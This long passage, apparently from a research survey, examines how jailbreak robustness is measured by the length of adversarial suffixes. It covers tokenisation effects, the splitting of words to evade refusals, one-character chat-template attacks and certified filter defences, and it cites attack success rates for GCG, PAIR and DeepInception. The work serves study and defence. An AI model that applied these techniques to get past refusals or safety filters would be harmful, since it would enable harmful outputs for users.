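Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, describe as follows. The vocabulary starts with single characters. The algorithm finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large collection of text, merges the pair into a new token, adds it to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. To split a new text, the tokeniser breaks it into characters and applies the same merges in the same order.

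Suppose one tokeniser learned to join "t" and "h", next "th" and "e", and finally "the" and "n". It encodes "then" as one token. Another tokeniser, trained on different text, learned to join "e" and "n" before it learned to join "th" and "e", so it splits the word into two tokens, "th" and "en".

A merge-based tokeniser applies its merges in a fixed order. In an example from *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), a tokeniser splits "information" into "inform" and "ation". Adding "infor" and "mation" to its vocabulary does not change this split, because the tokeniser applies the older merges first.

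Token counts for short texts can differ greatly between tokenisers. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes 4 to 9 tokens, depending on the model, and that a simple 12-word sentence takes 15 to 18. The differences shrink over long English texts. *OckBench* (2025) reports a spread of at most 10% between mainstream tokenisers on one model's written answers. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) reports that the highest count is 1.22 times the lowest for English, but more than 5 times the lowest for Tamil and Khmer.

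Optimised suffixes are short and often look like gibberish, so the figures for long English texts may understate how much tokenisation changes the measured length. When Roberts and colleagues replaced random characters in an essay, the number of characters per token fell exponentially as they replaced more of the text.

A developer can also change the tokeniser between versions. Anthropic said that the tokeniser of Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, produces roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before for the same input. Willison measured a factor of 1.46 on one long prompt (*Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*). At a factor of 1.35, a 20-token suffix becomes 27 tokens long, though its text is the same. The newer model would look harder to jailbreak even if its safety training were identical.

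### Converting tokens to bits

Counting in bits of control, as Fort did (k · log₂V for k tokens), corrects for the size of the vocabulary. Here are two invented models:

| Model | Vocabulary | Bits per token | Shortest jailbreak | Bits of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32,000 | 14.97 | 12 tokens | 179.6 |
| B | 256,000 | 17.97 | 10 tokens | 179.7 |

Model B looks weaker when length is measured in tokens, but the two models are equal when it is measured in bits. B's vocabulary is eight times as large as the other model's, so each of its tokens carries three more bits. In both cases the attacker chose from about 10^54 possible strings.

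This calculation treats every vocabulary entry as an equally good choice, but most are probably poor ones. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) tested random suffixes without a search and concluded that they don't explain the success of its attack. Some entries are also duplicates. Geh and colleagues counted 8,381 pairs of tokens in Gemma 2 that spell the same string.

Suppose that only 1% of each vocabulary is useful to an attacker. A then has 320 useful tokens at each position and B has 2,560, so the totals fall to 100 bits for A and 113 for B, and A looks weaker. But B's extra entries may be mostly words from other languages that don't help with an English request, so that B also has only 320 useful tokens. Its total would then be 83 bits, and B would look weaker again. We can use bit counts to compare the two models only if we know how many tokens are useful, which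 is hard to measure.

Measuring length in bits has a different problem when the added text is readable, because the same text can take more or fewer bits depending on the vocabulary size. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) studied untrained language models that give every token the same probability. Under such a model, a text's negative log-likelihood in bits is its number of tokens times log₂V, where V is the vocabulary size. This is the same formula as bits of control. A larger vocabulary splits the text into fewer tokens, but each token takes more bits, and the two effects don't cancel. For English web text, the total was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, compared with 504 for Hindi and about 117,000 for Russian.

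In one test, the correct answers to a set of exam questions averaged 44 bytes, or roughly 44 English characters. An answer of that length came to about 135 bits with a vocabulary of 39,000 and about 163 bits with a vocabulary of a million. If a 44-character sentence jailbroke two models with these vocabularies, the one with the larger vocabulary would seem to need 28 more bits of control, even though the attacker typed the same sentence into both.

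### Sequences that nobody can type

Searches such as GCG choose tokens, but a person using a chatbot types text, which the tokeniser may split into a different sequence from the one the search found. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025) gives the example of a model that generates the token "no" and then the token "body". The tokeniser encodes the resulting text, "nobody", as a single token, so the sequence shrinks from two tokens to one.

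Some vocabulary entries can never come from typed text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) calls them unreachable tokens. The basic test is to turn a token into text, tokenise the text, and check whether the same token comes back.

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for jailbreak research, checked 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 GCG runs and rejected 56.4% of them because typed text would not reproduce the tokens. An older filter rejected 54.7%. It missed merges between the suffix and the text on either side because it tokenised the suffix by itself. The gap is small on average, but it affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases the stricter check removed up to 15% more candidates.

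Ordinary text returns to the same tokens after decoding and re-encoding far more often than text found by adversarial search. Yan and Murawaki had three language models write 1,000 texts at each of several lengths. Between 3.9% and 8.7% of the texts re-encoded to a different token sequence at 25 tokens, and between 34% and 66% did at 400 tokens. A model writing normally mostly follows the tokeniser's usual divisions, but a search that selects only for successful attacks need not.

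Converting a suffix to text and back to tokens can change its length. A 12-token suffix might come back as 11 tokens or 14, and it might no longer work. A researcher should tokenise the complete prompt again, record the new count and test the typed version on new answers. Comparing the two counts isn't enough, because an attack can keep its length but have different tokens and fail. An unchanged count is enough for *Look It Up* (2026), a method for hiding a watermark in model-written text, because each token carries one bit of the watermark.

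If 56.4% of all sequences were untypable, rejecting them would lose the attacker only about 1.2 bits in total, out of about 300 for a 20-token suffix. By the counting argument, the shortest typable jailbreak should be hardly longer than the shortest jailbreak of any kind. Hayase and colleagues re-tokenised each candidate during their search and saw no effect on the search's success. In the *AdversariaLLM* tests, correcting this and other tokenisation errors raised GCG's measured success by up to 28% on some models.

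Someone who runs an open-weight model can feed it token IDs directly instead of typing text. The minimal length in tokens for this attacker is never greater than for one who types, because direct input allows every token sequence that typed text can produce. Researchers should state which attacker they assume.

Merges at the edge of the suffix also make "added tokens" ambiguous. If a request ends in "no" and the attacker types "body" straight after it, the prompt may contain as many tokens as before. The added length, measured as the difference in token count, would then be zero even though the attacker typed four characters.

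### Jailbreaks with no added suffix

Some attacks add no text after the request, so there is no added length to measure. Geh and colleagues kept the text of each request and changed only how it was split into tokens. For example, Llama 3's tokeniser splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but "peng" and "uin" spell the same word. Models can often understand these unusual splits because they learned from enormous amounts of text. Safety training uses far less data, and Geh and colleagues suspected that the refusals it teaches depend on the standard split.

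One study measured how far a division of a text into tokens is from the standard one by counting the tokens that must be inserted to get there, ignoring deletions. Using only one harmful request, it sampled 16 divisions at each distance and 32 answers to each division, and scored how much harmful help the answers gave. The standard division tended to score lowest, and scores tended to rise with distance. For Llama 3, scores fell again at large distances, possibly because the model was losing the meaning of the request.

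Searching for the most effective division into tokens raised Llama 3's average harmfulness score on AdvBench, measured from 0 to 1, to 0.275. The score was 0.023 with the standard division and 0.073 with GCG suffixes. On Gemma 2, the search scored about the same as GCG (0.150 against 0.170).

This attack adds no characters to the request, but it requires control over how the whole request is split into tokens, which an ordinary chatbot user doesn't have. A service that accepts only text tokenises the request in the standard way, so the attack can't be used against it.

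Changing a few characters inside the request has a similar effect and works through typed text. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (July 2026), Li, Wu and Liu tested models from five families with an algorithm that inserts characters into words so that the tokeniser breaks them into unfamiliar pieces. Every original letter stays in place, so a person can still read the request. On 80% to 100% of the prompts that a model would otherwise have refused, depending on the model, the insertions made the most likely agreeing first token more probable than the most likely refusing one.

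Flipping the first token doesn't always produce a harmful answer. A judge model read four of the models' answers to 167 flipped prompts and rated 18% of them fully harmful and 30% partly harmful. These four models had refused 189 prompts before the attack, so it got at least partly harmful answers on about 42% of them.

In the same study, the effect of changing one character ranged from large to almost none. The researchers made about 520,000 single-character substitutions in requests to four models. Every substitution changed the tokenisation, but only 13% to 25% noticeably changed the model's preference for refusing. The sensitive positions were mostly in safety-related words. The researchers also searched 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets and found no prompts with words deliberately broken up in this way, which may explain why the models don't refuse them. However,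 the search would have missed many prompts with only a few insertions, and the developers' own training data may differ.

An attacker can also leave the user's message completely alone. A chat template is the fixed text that a system wraps around the message, ending with a marker where the model's answer begins. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, noticed by accident that one extra character at the very end of the template could stop a model from refusing. They tested 100 harmful requests on each model and counted an answer as harmful if it contained no refusal phrase:

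| Model | Unchanged template | One character added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon 7B | 73% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |

The refusal-phrase judge agreed with a human check on 74 of 80 answers, so the large differences are probably real. These are old models, and the attacker has to edit a part of the prompt that most chatbot users can't.

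Tokenisation helps to explain the effect. The space character is extremely common, but BPE usually joins it to the text beside it, so it is rarely a token on its own. When it is a separate token in ordinary web text, a number usually follows. Several of the models therefore began their answers with a number, as if writing a list, and went on to comply. But Vicuna and Llama 2 share a tokeniser and are at opposite ends of the table. The tokeniser can create this kind of weakness, but whether the attack succeeds depends on training.

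For Vicuna, the minimal length at this position was a single token for nearly every request. When Lin and colleagues ran GCG with only one token, most of the tokens it found were less effective than ordinary punctuation they tried by hand. Testing every token individually would have been more reliable.

### Which unit answers which question

No single unit covers all of these cases:

| Unit | Question it answers | Main weakness |
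|---|---|---|
| Tokens | How many of the model's own units must the attacker control? | Counts from different tokenisers aren't comparable |
| Characters | How much text must someone type? | Gives zero when only the division into tokens changes |
| Edits | How far is the attack from the original request? | One character edit can change several tokens |
| Bits | How many inputs could the attacker have chosen from? | Counts useless tokens as if they were useful |

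Tokens are the natural unit for following one model through successive rounds of safety training, as long as its tokeniser stays the same. They also work for comparing two models with the same tokeniser, such as Vicuna and Llama 2. Characters are the easiest unit to defend when the tokenisers differ, because a 40-character input takes the same typing whichever model it targets, although one emoji can take up as many tokens as several letters.

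The shortest jailbreak in tokens need not be the shortest in characters. A search that minimises tokens does not penalise long words, since a long word that is a single token counts the same as a comma. If model A can be jailbroken with 12 tokens (30 characters) and model B with 10 tokens (45 characters), A is weaker in characters, B is weaker in tokens, and with the vocabularies above they tie in bits. Estimating the minimal number of characters properly requires a search that minimises characters, because converting the result of a token search gives only an upper bound.

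Of these units, only edits can describe every attack in this section that changes the request itself, including one that only changes how the request is split into tokens. Researchers must specify whether they count edits to tokens or to characters, since a single typed character can turn one familiar token into three unfamiliar ones. Bits are best used only as a check on comparisons between vocabularies of very different sizes. If one model looks weaker than another when length is measured in tokens but equally robust when it is measured in bits, the gap in tokens may come from the vocabulary alone.

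## Can a defence prove or raise the minimal length?

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the minimal length, and testing every shorter string to get a lower bound becomes impractical at about three tokens. This testing is unnecessary if a defence's design guarantees that no added text up to a certain length gets a harmful request through. That length, called the certified length, is a lower bound on the minimal length of the defended system.

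### Deleting tokens and checking what is left

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, propose a defence called erase-and-check. It puts a safety filter, a program that labels text as harmful or safe, in front of the chatbot. To protect against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the rest.
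3. Delete the last two tokens, then the last three, and so on up to 20, running the filter each time.
4. Reject the prompt if the filter labelled any of these 21 texts harmful.

Suppose the filter flags a certain harmful request, and an attacker adds a 12-token suffix to it. Once the procedure has deleted those 12 tokens, only the original request remains, which the filter flags, so the procedure rejects the prompt. The same reasoning applies to any suffix of 20 tokens or fewer, whichever tokens the attacker chose and however long the search for them took.

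The proof needs only one fact about the filter, which is that it flags the plain request. For any suffix of up to d tokens, where d is the maximum number of deletions,

share of attacked requests rejected ≥ share of plain requests flagged.

We can therefore measure the certified detection rate without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues tested two filters. Llama 2, prompted to classify text, flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 requests held out from its training.

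These rates limit how high the length curve can go. A jailbreak has to get past the filter, so with DistilBERT the curve for those 120 requests stays at 0% up to 20 tokens.

Most of the defence's robustness comes from the deletions. A version of GCG adapted to attack the DistilBERT filter without the deletions cut the filter's detection rate from 100% to zero with 12 added tokens.

With the Llama 2 filter, the guarantee is weaker than it looks because the filter's answers vary from run to run. If it flags a request 92% of the time, the guarantee allows an attacker who submits the same prompt ten times up to a 57% chance of getting past the filter at least once. DistilBERT always gives the same answer, so repeated tries don't help the attacker.

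### What the guarantee costs

An attacker can also put tokens in the middle of a request. Erase-and-check covers this by deleting every block of up to d neighbouring tokens, or, if the added tokens may be scattered, every combination of up to d tokens. The number of texts to check then grows quickly. For a 30-token input, not counting the input itself, the numbers are:

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Checks for up to 3 tokens | Checks for up to 6 tokens |
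|---|---|---|
| At the end | 3 | 6 |
| In one block anywhere | 87 | 165 |
| Scattered anywhere | 4,525 | 768,211 |

With DistilBERT on one graphics processor, Kumar and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds per prompt to defend against an adversarial block of up to 30 tokens. When the adversarial tokens were scattered, the time rose from 0.32 seconds for two tokens to 4.59 for four and 28.11 for six. A provider could probably accept a delay of 0.3 seconds per prompt, but not 28.

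Each check also adds a chance of flagging a harmless prompt by mistake. For suffixes of up to 30 tokens, the Llama 2 filter accepted at least 97% of safe prompts and DistilBERT at least 98%. When the defence had to cover inserted blocks, Llama 2's accuracy fell so fast that the researchers tested it only up to 12 tokens. DistilBERT still accepted 98.3% at 30 tokens, probably because its training data included safe prompts with pieces missing. That is two false alarms in 120 prompts, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be around 5%. ChatGPT wrote the safe prompts, and questions from real users may be harder to classify.

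Some false alarms are hard to avoid. If a baseball fan asks "How do I steal second base?", deleting the end of the question leaves "How do I steal", which a filter might reasonably flag. A larger d exposes more of these fragments to the filter. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, also point out that a few added words, such as an instruction not to answer, can make a harmful request harmless, but erase-and-check will still reject it.

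A defence that rejects every prompt has an infinite certified length, so a certified length means little without the false alarm rate beside it.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the filter, not the language model behind it. Two models behind the same filter get the same certified length, even if one refuses nearly everything and the other refuses nothing, so the certified length can't be used to compare the models' robustness. The guarantee also doesn't apply when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it without the filter.

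The guarantee also requires the original request to be left intact, so that one of the deletions can recover it. It does not cover reworded requests. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested erase-and-check against jailbreaks that reword the whole request, and the attack success rate was 13.16% whether the procedure erased a tenth of the prompt or half of it.

Tokenisation leaves a smaller gap. The proof assumes that the prompt consists of the request's tokens followed by the attacker's tokens. If the end of the request and the start of the attacker's text merge into one token, as "no" and "body" do, deleting tokens from the end never leaves exactly the original request. A filter would probably still flag the request without its last word, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

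### Certificates based on random changes

Chen and colleagues use randomised smoothing, a method from computer vision, to certify a detector against an attacker who replaces tokens anywhere in the prompt. The defence makes many copies of the prompt and hides each token with probability β, say 10%. Another model fills in the hidden tokens, and the detector labels each copy. The defence rejects the prompt if the share of copies labelled harmful reaches a cut-off.

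To see why this gives a guarantee, suppose the attacker replaces k tokens. The noise hides all k of them in a share β^k of the copies, and those copies look just like copies of the original prompt. If the detector flags every copy of the original, it must flag at least β^k of the copies of the attacked prompt.

With β = 0.1, that share falls from 1% for two replaced tokens to 0.01% for four. To certify anything useful, Chen and colleagues had to set the cut-off at 0.0046%, or about one copy in 22,000. At these settings, even a perfect detector can't be certified against more than four replaced tokens. With a cut-off of 10%, the average number of certified tokens fell to zero.

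On 50 short AdvBench requests, the average certified number of replaced tokens ranged from about 1 with Vicuna as the detector to 2 with GPT-4o. The average can't go much higher, because by the researchers' own reading of the requests, replacing about three well-chosen tokens is enough on average to remove the harmful meaning, and a detector shouldn't flag what is left.

They also certified a detector based on Llama 3 8B in a suffix setting, with average results of 6.57 tokens when the noise hid tokens and 6.41 when it swapped them for random ones. The defence added padding to the end of the request and applied noise to everything after the first ten tokens, which it kept fixed. The results count only tokens replaced within the noisy region. They don't cover insertions or deletions, so they aren't certified lengths for an arbitrary suffix, and we can't compare them with the 20 or 30 tokens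 of erase-and-check. Each request needed a million noisy copies, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight graphics processors.

Any certified length must hold for every suffix up to that length, not only those of exactly that length. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a defence that always deletes the last two tokens. It removes every two-token suffix, but if the attacker adds only one token, it also deletes the last token of the request.

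SmoothLLM (Robey) also adds random noise, but it does so by changing characters, and it takes a majority vote over the model's answers. Its guarantee requires the suffix to be "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that the success rate falls gradually as more characters change, instead of dropping to zero. In their fitted curve for GCG on Llama 2, about 30% of attacks work with no characters changed and 4% with six changed, and the rate never falls below 1.3%.

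They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack works at most a small share of the time after k characters are changed. This is more realistic, but the share is measured on particular attacks. They found that it takes more changed characters to disrupt the rewriting attack PAIR than GCG. A future attack could withstand more changes, so the result doesn't bound the minimal length. Also, k counts characters that the defence changes, not text that the attacker adds.

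Experiments can't easily fill the gap. Chen and colleagues attacked several defences with 20-token suffixes, using a search that accounted for the whole defended system. Under attack, almost all the defences without randomness refused only 0% to 2% of requests. One of these put safety reminders in the prompt, which should raise the upper bound that Wolf and colleagues derived. Randomised defences still refused 62% to 88% of requests. Chen and colleagues don't take this as evidence of real robustness, because random noise can make a search fail even when a working suffix exists.

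### Training against short suffixes

Training changes the model itself, so it could raise the model's own minimal length. In adversarial training, the developer searches for suffixes that jailbreak the current model, trains the model to refuse the same requests with those suffixes attached, and repeats. The developer also trains on ordinary instructions so that the model stays useful.

Adversarial training takes longer with longer suffixes. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, training Vicuna-7B took 10.2 hours with 5-token suffixes, 13.8 with 20 and 20.4 with 50. The paper examines whether training on short suffixes also protects against long ones.

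Its theory concerns a much simpler system, a transformer with a single attention layer and no nonlinear steps. The input is a list of N worked examples, each a vector x with a number y that depends linearly on x, followed by a new x whose y the model has to predict. The attacker adds M more examples at the end and shifts the x in each by a limited distance to make the prediction as wrong as possible. Training uses attacks with m shifted examples.

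The researchers prove an upper bound on the trained model's error under attack. The part of it that depends on the two attack lengths is proportional to

N² · M² / m⁴.

This is N² times the fourth power of √M/m. Making the attack four times as long multiplies M² by 16, and doubling the training length multiplies m⁴ by 16, so the two changes cancel. Therefore, if training on 10-token suffixes were enough against 30-token attacks, training on 20-token suffixes should be enough against 120-token attacks.

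To connect this to language models, the researchers treat each token as a vector with a single 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary. Replacing a padding token with an adversarial one then moves the vector a fixed distance, much as the attacker shifts x. Both kinds of training also look for the worst suffix and then fit the model to it.

I find the analogy suggestive at most, because it leaves out what makes a jailbreak a jailbreak.

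The regression model doesn't refuse requests, and its attacker only wants it to output a wrong number. The proof also assumes that the suffix isn't much longer than the original input, whereas a 120-token suffix is several times as long as a typical one-sentence request. Keeping √M/m constant only keeps the bound at the same order of magnitude, which doesn't guarantee that the error is small. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the square-root rule holds for chatbots.

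The researchers trained five open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens. They then attacked each model with five suffix methods at eight lengths from 5 to 120 tokens, using 100 harmful requests. Training with 20-token suffixes cut the attack success rate by at least 30% in every setting, including 120-token attacks.

The success rate of GCG, the attack used in training, correlated with √M/m on all five models, with coefficients above 0.7. For BEAST and GCQ, which were not used in training, the correlation appeared on only some of the models, and it was zero for GCQ on Llama 3 8B. The other two attacks almost always failed after training, which left little variation to explain.

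These correlations support the general claim that robustness improves with longer training suffixes and declines with longer attacks. They are weaker evidence for the square root, because a success rate that depended on M/m, for example, would also correlate with √M/m.

The results also don't prove that the minimal length rose, because training may only have made short jailbreaks harder to find. By the counting argument, training would have to make working strings about 32,000 times rarer to raise the minimal length by one token, but a much smaller drop in their number could make a search fail.

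Some of the protection extended beyond suffixes. DeepInception, an attack that hides the request inside nested fictional scenes, succeeded on 76% of requests for Vicuna and 89% for Qwen2.5 before training. Its success rate fell to zero after training with 20-token suffixes on Vicuna and with only 5-token suffixes on Qwen2.5. Training was less effective against PAIR, and it made the models somewhat less useful, though their answers still roughly matched or beat those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci-003, in an automated comparison.

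### More time to reason

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tests whether longer reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. The experiments vary both attack length and reasoning time, so the results are relevant to minimal length.

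Most of the tests used arithmetic. The model had to solve a problem and ignore any text between two markers, where the attacker could write almost anything. In the many-shot attack, the attacker filled that space with examples of the wrong behaviour, such as answering 42 to every question. Longer attacks succeeded more often. But at any fixed length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, so the attacker needed more tokens to reach the same success rate.

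One exception was an attack meant to make the model give the correct answer multiplied by seven. The attack failed when the model reasoned very little, worked better with more reasoning, and failed again with still more. Zaremba and colleagues think that at the lowest level the model lacked the computation to follow the attacker's pattern.

They also let the attacker feed optimised vectors directly into the model, as Fort did, and varied the number of vectors. More reasoning helped the model resist these attacks too, but with enough vectors the attacker still succeeded at every reasoning level they tested.

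The evidence is much weaker for actual jailbreaks. On harmful requests, the many-shot attack succeeded less than 5% of the time, or up to 25% when the researchers put the requests in the past tense, and longer reasoning did not clearly improve robustness. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since people often disagree about whether an answer to such a request breaks the rules. Human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, but this is a count of attempts, not tokens.

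Longer reasoning raised the attack length needed to make a model ignore a clear instruction, at least for one fixed attack not optimised to be short. Nobody has shown that it also lengthens the shortest suffix that breaks a refusal.

Later studies suggest that the benefit of extra reasoning depends on the model and on what the attacker can see. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, though less robust models also gain when the attack is small enough. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) finds that smaller open-weight models also benefit if their reasoning is hidden. When the attacker could see the reasoning, more of it consistently made the models easier to attack.

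## How can two models be compared by minimal length?

We can't rank two models by comparing the lengths of the shortest jailbreaks found in two separate studies, because when a short jailbreak exists but is hard to find, the search returns a longer one or none.

This happened with Llama 2 7B. The Semantic Representation Attack, which needed fewer than 3 added tokens on average for ten other models, succeeded on only 30% of requests for this one. A follow-up, *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), ran the search on the more compliant Vicuna 7B and tested the inputs it found on Llama 2. The success rate rose to 100%, with a tenth of the search budget. It also rose from 45% to 100% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 42% to 93% on R2D2, the model trained to resist GCG. The paper's explanation is that the Llama models consider only a narrow range of continuations, which gives a search few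 options to explore. It reports no lengths for the new successes, so Llama 2 may still need more tokens than Vicuna, but the original failures are not evidence that it does.

The comparison also depends on access to the models. Anyone can run a gradient-based search on an open-weight model, while an outsider attacking a closed model can only send queries or reuse text found on another model. Closed services often add a filter too. In the same study, the attack's best success rate was 47% on GPT-4.1 and 19% on GPT-5, two OpenAI models from 2025. In many of the failures, the model had begun a harmful answer before a separate filter blocked it, so a length measured this way would reflect both the model and the filter. The GPT-5 rate ranged from 2% to 19% depending on a single setting of the search.

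Developers also disagree about what a model should refuse. If one developer permits crude insults and another forbids them, a request for an insult has a minimal length of zero on the first model by design.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer rest on success rates that are not comparable, or on measurements with low validity. Comparisons of minimal lengths can mislead for the same reasons.

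### A protocol for comparing two models

A fair comparison would go roughly like this:

1. **Use the same requests, all of them forbidden by both developers.** Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, found that the computation needed to jailbreak one model varied about fivefold between categories of harm, so two different lists of requests could create a gap by themselves. Report how many requests each model answers with nothing added, then compare lengths on the requests that both refuse. If each model keeps its own list of refused requests, the more permissive model is left with only the ones it refuses most firmly, which flatters it.
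2. **Fix the judge, the threshold τ and the number of answers sampled.** Each model should run with its developer's own chat template, because common software often gets these wrong. The software can also change a model's answers by processing several prompts at once. In tests by *AdversariaLLM*, standard software reproduced Llama 3.1 8B's one-at-a-time answers only 19% of the time, even with greedy decoding. The final suffixes should therefore pass their retest one at a time.
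3. **Run several attack families, with the same access to both models.** If one model is closed, the main comparison should use only attacks that work through queries. Shorter lengths found with the open model's weights belong in a separate column.
4. **Give every search the same budget.** Count the candidates it tries, and keep that count apart from the answers sampled to confirm a success. An equal budget in arithmetic operations would let the attacker try fewer candidates on a larger model, which would make the larger model look more robust.
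5. **Keep the shortest confirmed success for each request and publish the whole length curve.** Show the failed searches as failures.
6. **Report bits of control next to tokens** if the vocabularies differ in size.
7. **Repeat everything with a budget ten times as large** and see whether the ranking survives.

A comparison of two models should also include the tests with known solutions. If a search solves 60% of them on one model and 20% on the other, its failures on the second model are much weaker evidence that no short adversarial input exists.

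### Two models whose curves cross

Here is the protocol applied to two invented models, D and E, with 100 requests and searches of up to 40 tokens. The table gives the share of requests jailbroken:

| Tokens allowed | D | E | D, larger budget | E, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 30% | 11% | 32% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 27% | 48% |
| 10 | 55% | 45% | 57% | 66% |
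| 20 | 85% | 55% | 87% | 84% |
| 40 | 95% | 60% | 96% | 93% |

With the smaller budget, the curves cross somewhere between 5 and 10 tokens. D would look more robust in a study that allowed 5 tokens, and E would look much more robust in one that allowed 20. E has the higher median minimal length, because half of D's requests are jailbroken within 10 tokens, while E's curve passes 50% only between 10 and 20.

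Because both models faced the same requests, we can test whether each gap between them could be due to chance by looking at the requests that broke only one of them. Suppose that at 2 tokens, 24 requests broke only E and 4 broke only D. If the models were equally weak, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 5,500 comparisons. Suppose that at 10 tokens, 25 requests broke only D and 15 broke only E. A split at least this uneven would happen about 15% of the time, so we can't tell from the study which model is weaker at 10 tokens.

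The curves still cross when length is measured in bits instead of tokens. If D has a vocabulary of 32,000 and E one of 256,000, then 12 tokens on D and 10 on E both give the attacker about 180 bits. If D's curve is at 62% at 12 tokens, the gap in E's favour grows from 10 points to 17. At 90 bits (6 tokens on D and 5 on E), D still looks more robust if its curve is at 32%.

The larger search budget has a much bigger effect. D's curve barely moves, while E's rises from 55% to 84% at 20 tokens. E's advantage against long attacks came mostly from those attacks being hard to find, and the first run's median would have ranked the models wrongly. E's weakness at 2 tokens already appeared in the first run, and the larger search confirmed it.

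Even the second run doesn't prove that D is more robust than E at 2 tokens, because a better search might break as many requests on D as on E. Only an exhaustive search could show whether it is.

Exhaustive search is quick for a single token. With greedy decoding, trying every token on all 100 requests takes 3.2 million answers for D and 25.6 million for E, or about 5 minutes and 43 minutes at 10,000 answers a second. Trying every pair of tokens would take about four months for D and 21 years for E. We can therefore compare the models exactly at only one point on the curve, the share of requests jailbroken with at most one token.

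### A crossing between real models

Ehghaghi and colleagues found curves that cross in the same way, though they plotted success against the attacker's computation instead of length. They counted the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those of any helper model and the judge. For each attack, they recorded the average computation at which it had succeeded on half of the requests, or infinity if it never reached half.

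They compared Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with a version that had extra safety training. The figures below are for HarmBench requests, with at most ten steps per attack:

| Attack | Success on the original | Success on the safety-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, which rewrites the request | 98% | 75% |
| JailBroken, a set of fixed templates | 86% | 83% |
| GCG, which searches for a suffix | 36% | 67% |

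The original model resisted PAIR better when the attack used little computation, but the safety-trained version resisted better when it used more. Against GCG, the safety-trained version was weaker at every level of computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because its extra training used adversarial prompts in natural language, which look nothing like GCG's suffixes.

If we follow the protocol and keep the best result from any attack on each request, attacks succeeded on at least 98% of requests against the original model and at least 83% against the safety-trained version. The second figure could be as high as 100% if different attacks succeeded on different requests, so even the combined result doesn't show which model is more robust.

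Ten steps is also a very small budget for GCG, which Belkhiter and colleagues ran for 500 rounds in their study of AI agents. The GCG row may therefore show only which model can be jailbroken faster at the start of a search. However, the order of the models hardly changed when the researchers repeated their experiments on a second benchmark, with a rank correlation of at least 0.91 on every measure, so the rankings don't just reflect the choice of requests.

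### Comparing attacks that differ in fluency

Measuring only length gives five tokens of gibberish the same score as five ordinary words. *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko et al., 2024) instead compares attacks under limits on how unnatural the text may be and on total computation.

It measures unnaturalness by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

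perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n).

If three tokens have probabilities of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/5, the product of their inverses is 1,000, and the perplexity is the cube root of that, 10. Roughly, the text was as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens at each step.

Perplexity depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* reports the average perplexity of one list of plain harmful requests under four chat models, ranging from 17.7 with Vicuna 13B to 70.1 with Mistral 7B. A perplexity limit computed with the target model itself would therefore be stricter for some targets than for others.

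Boreiko and colleagues avoid this with an N-gram model, which estimates how likely a token is from how often it follows the tokens before it in a large collection of text, in their case a trillion tokens. It doesn't depend on any of the models under attack, so the same text gets the same score whichever model it targets. It is also easy to inspect, because you can trace an unlikely token to a rare combination in the counts.

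They then adapted popular attacks to search within both limits. Success rates against safety-trained models were lower than the original papers had reported, and attacks that optimise individual tokens did significantly better than attacks in which another language model writes the prompt. The effective attacks relied on rare pairs of neighbouring tokens. Some never occur in real text, and others are typical of particular sources such as Reddit or computer code.

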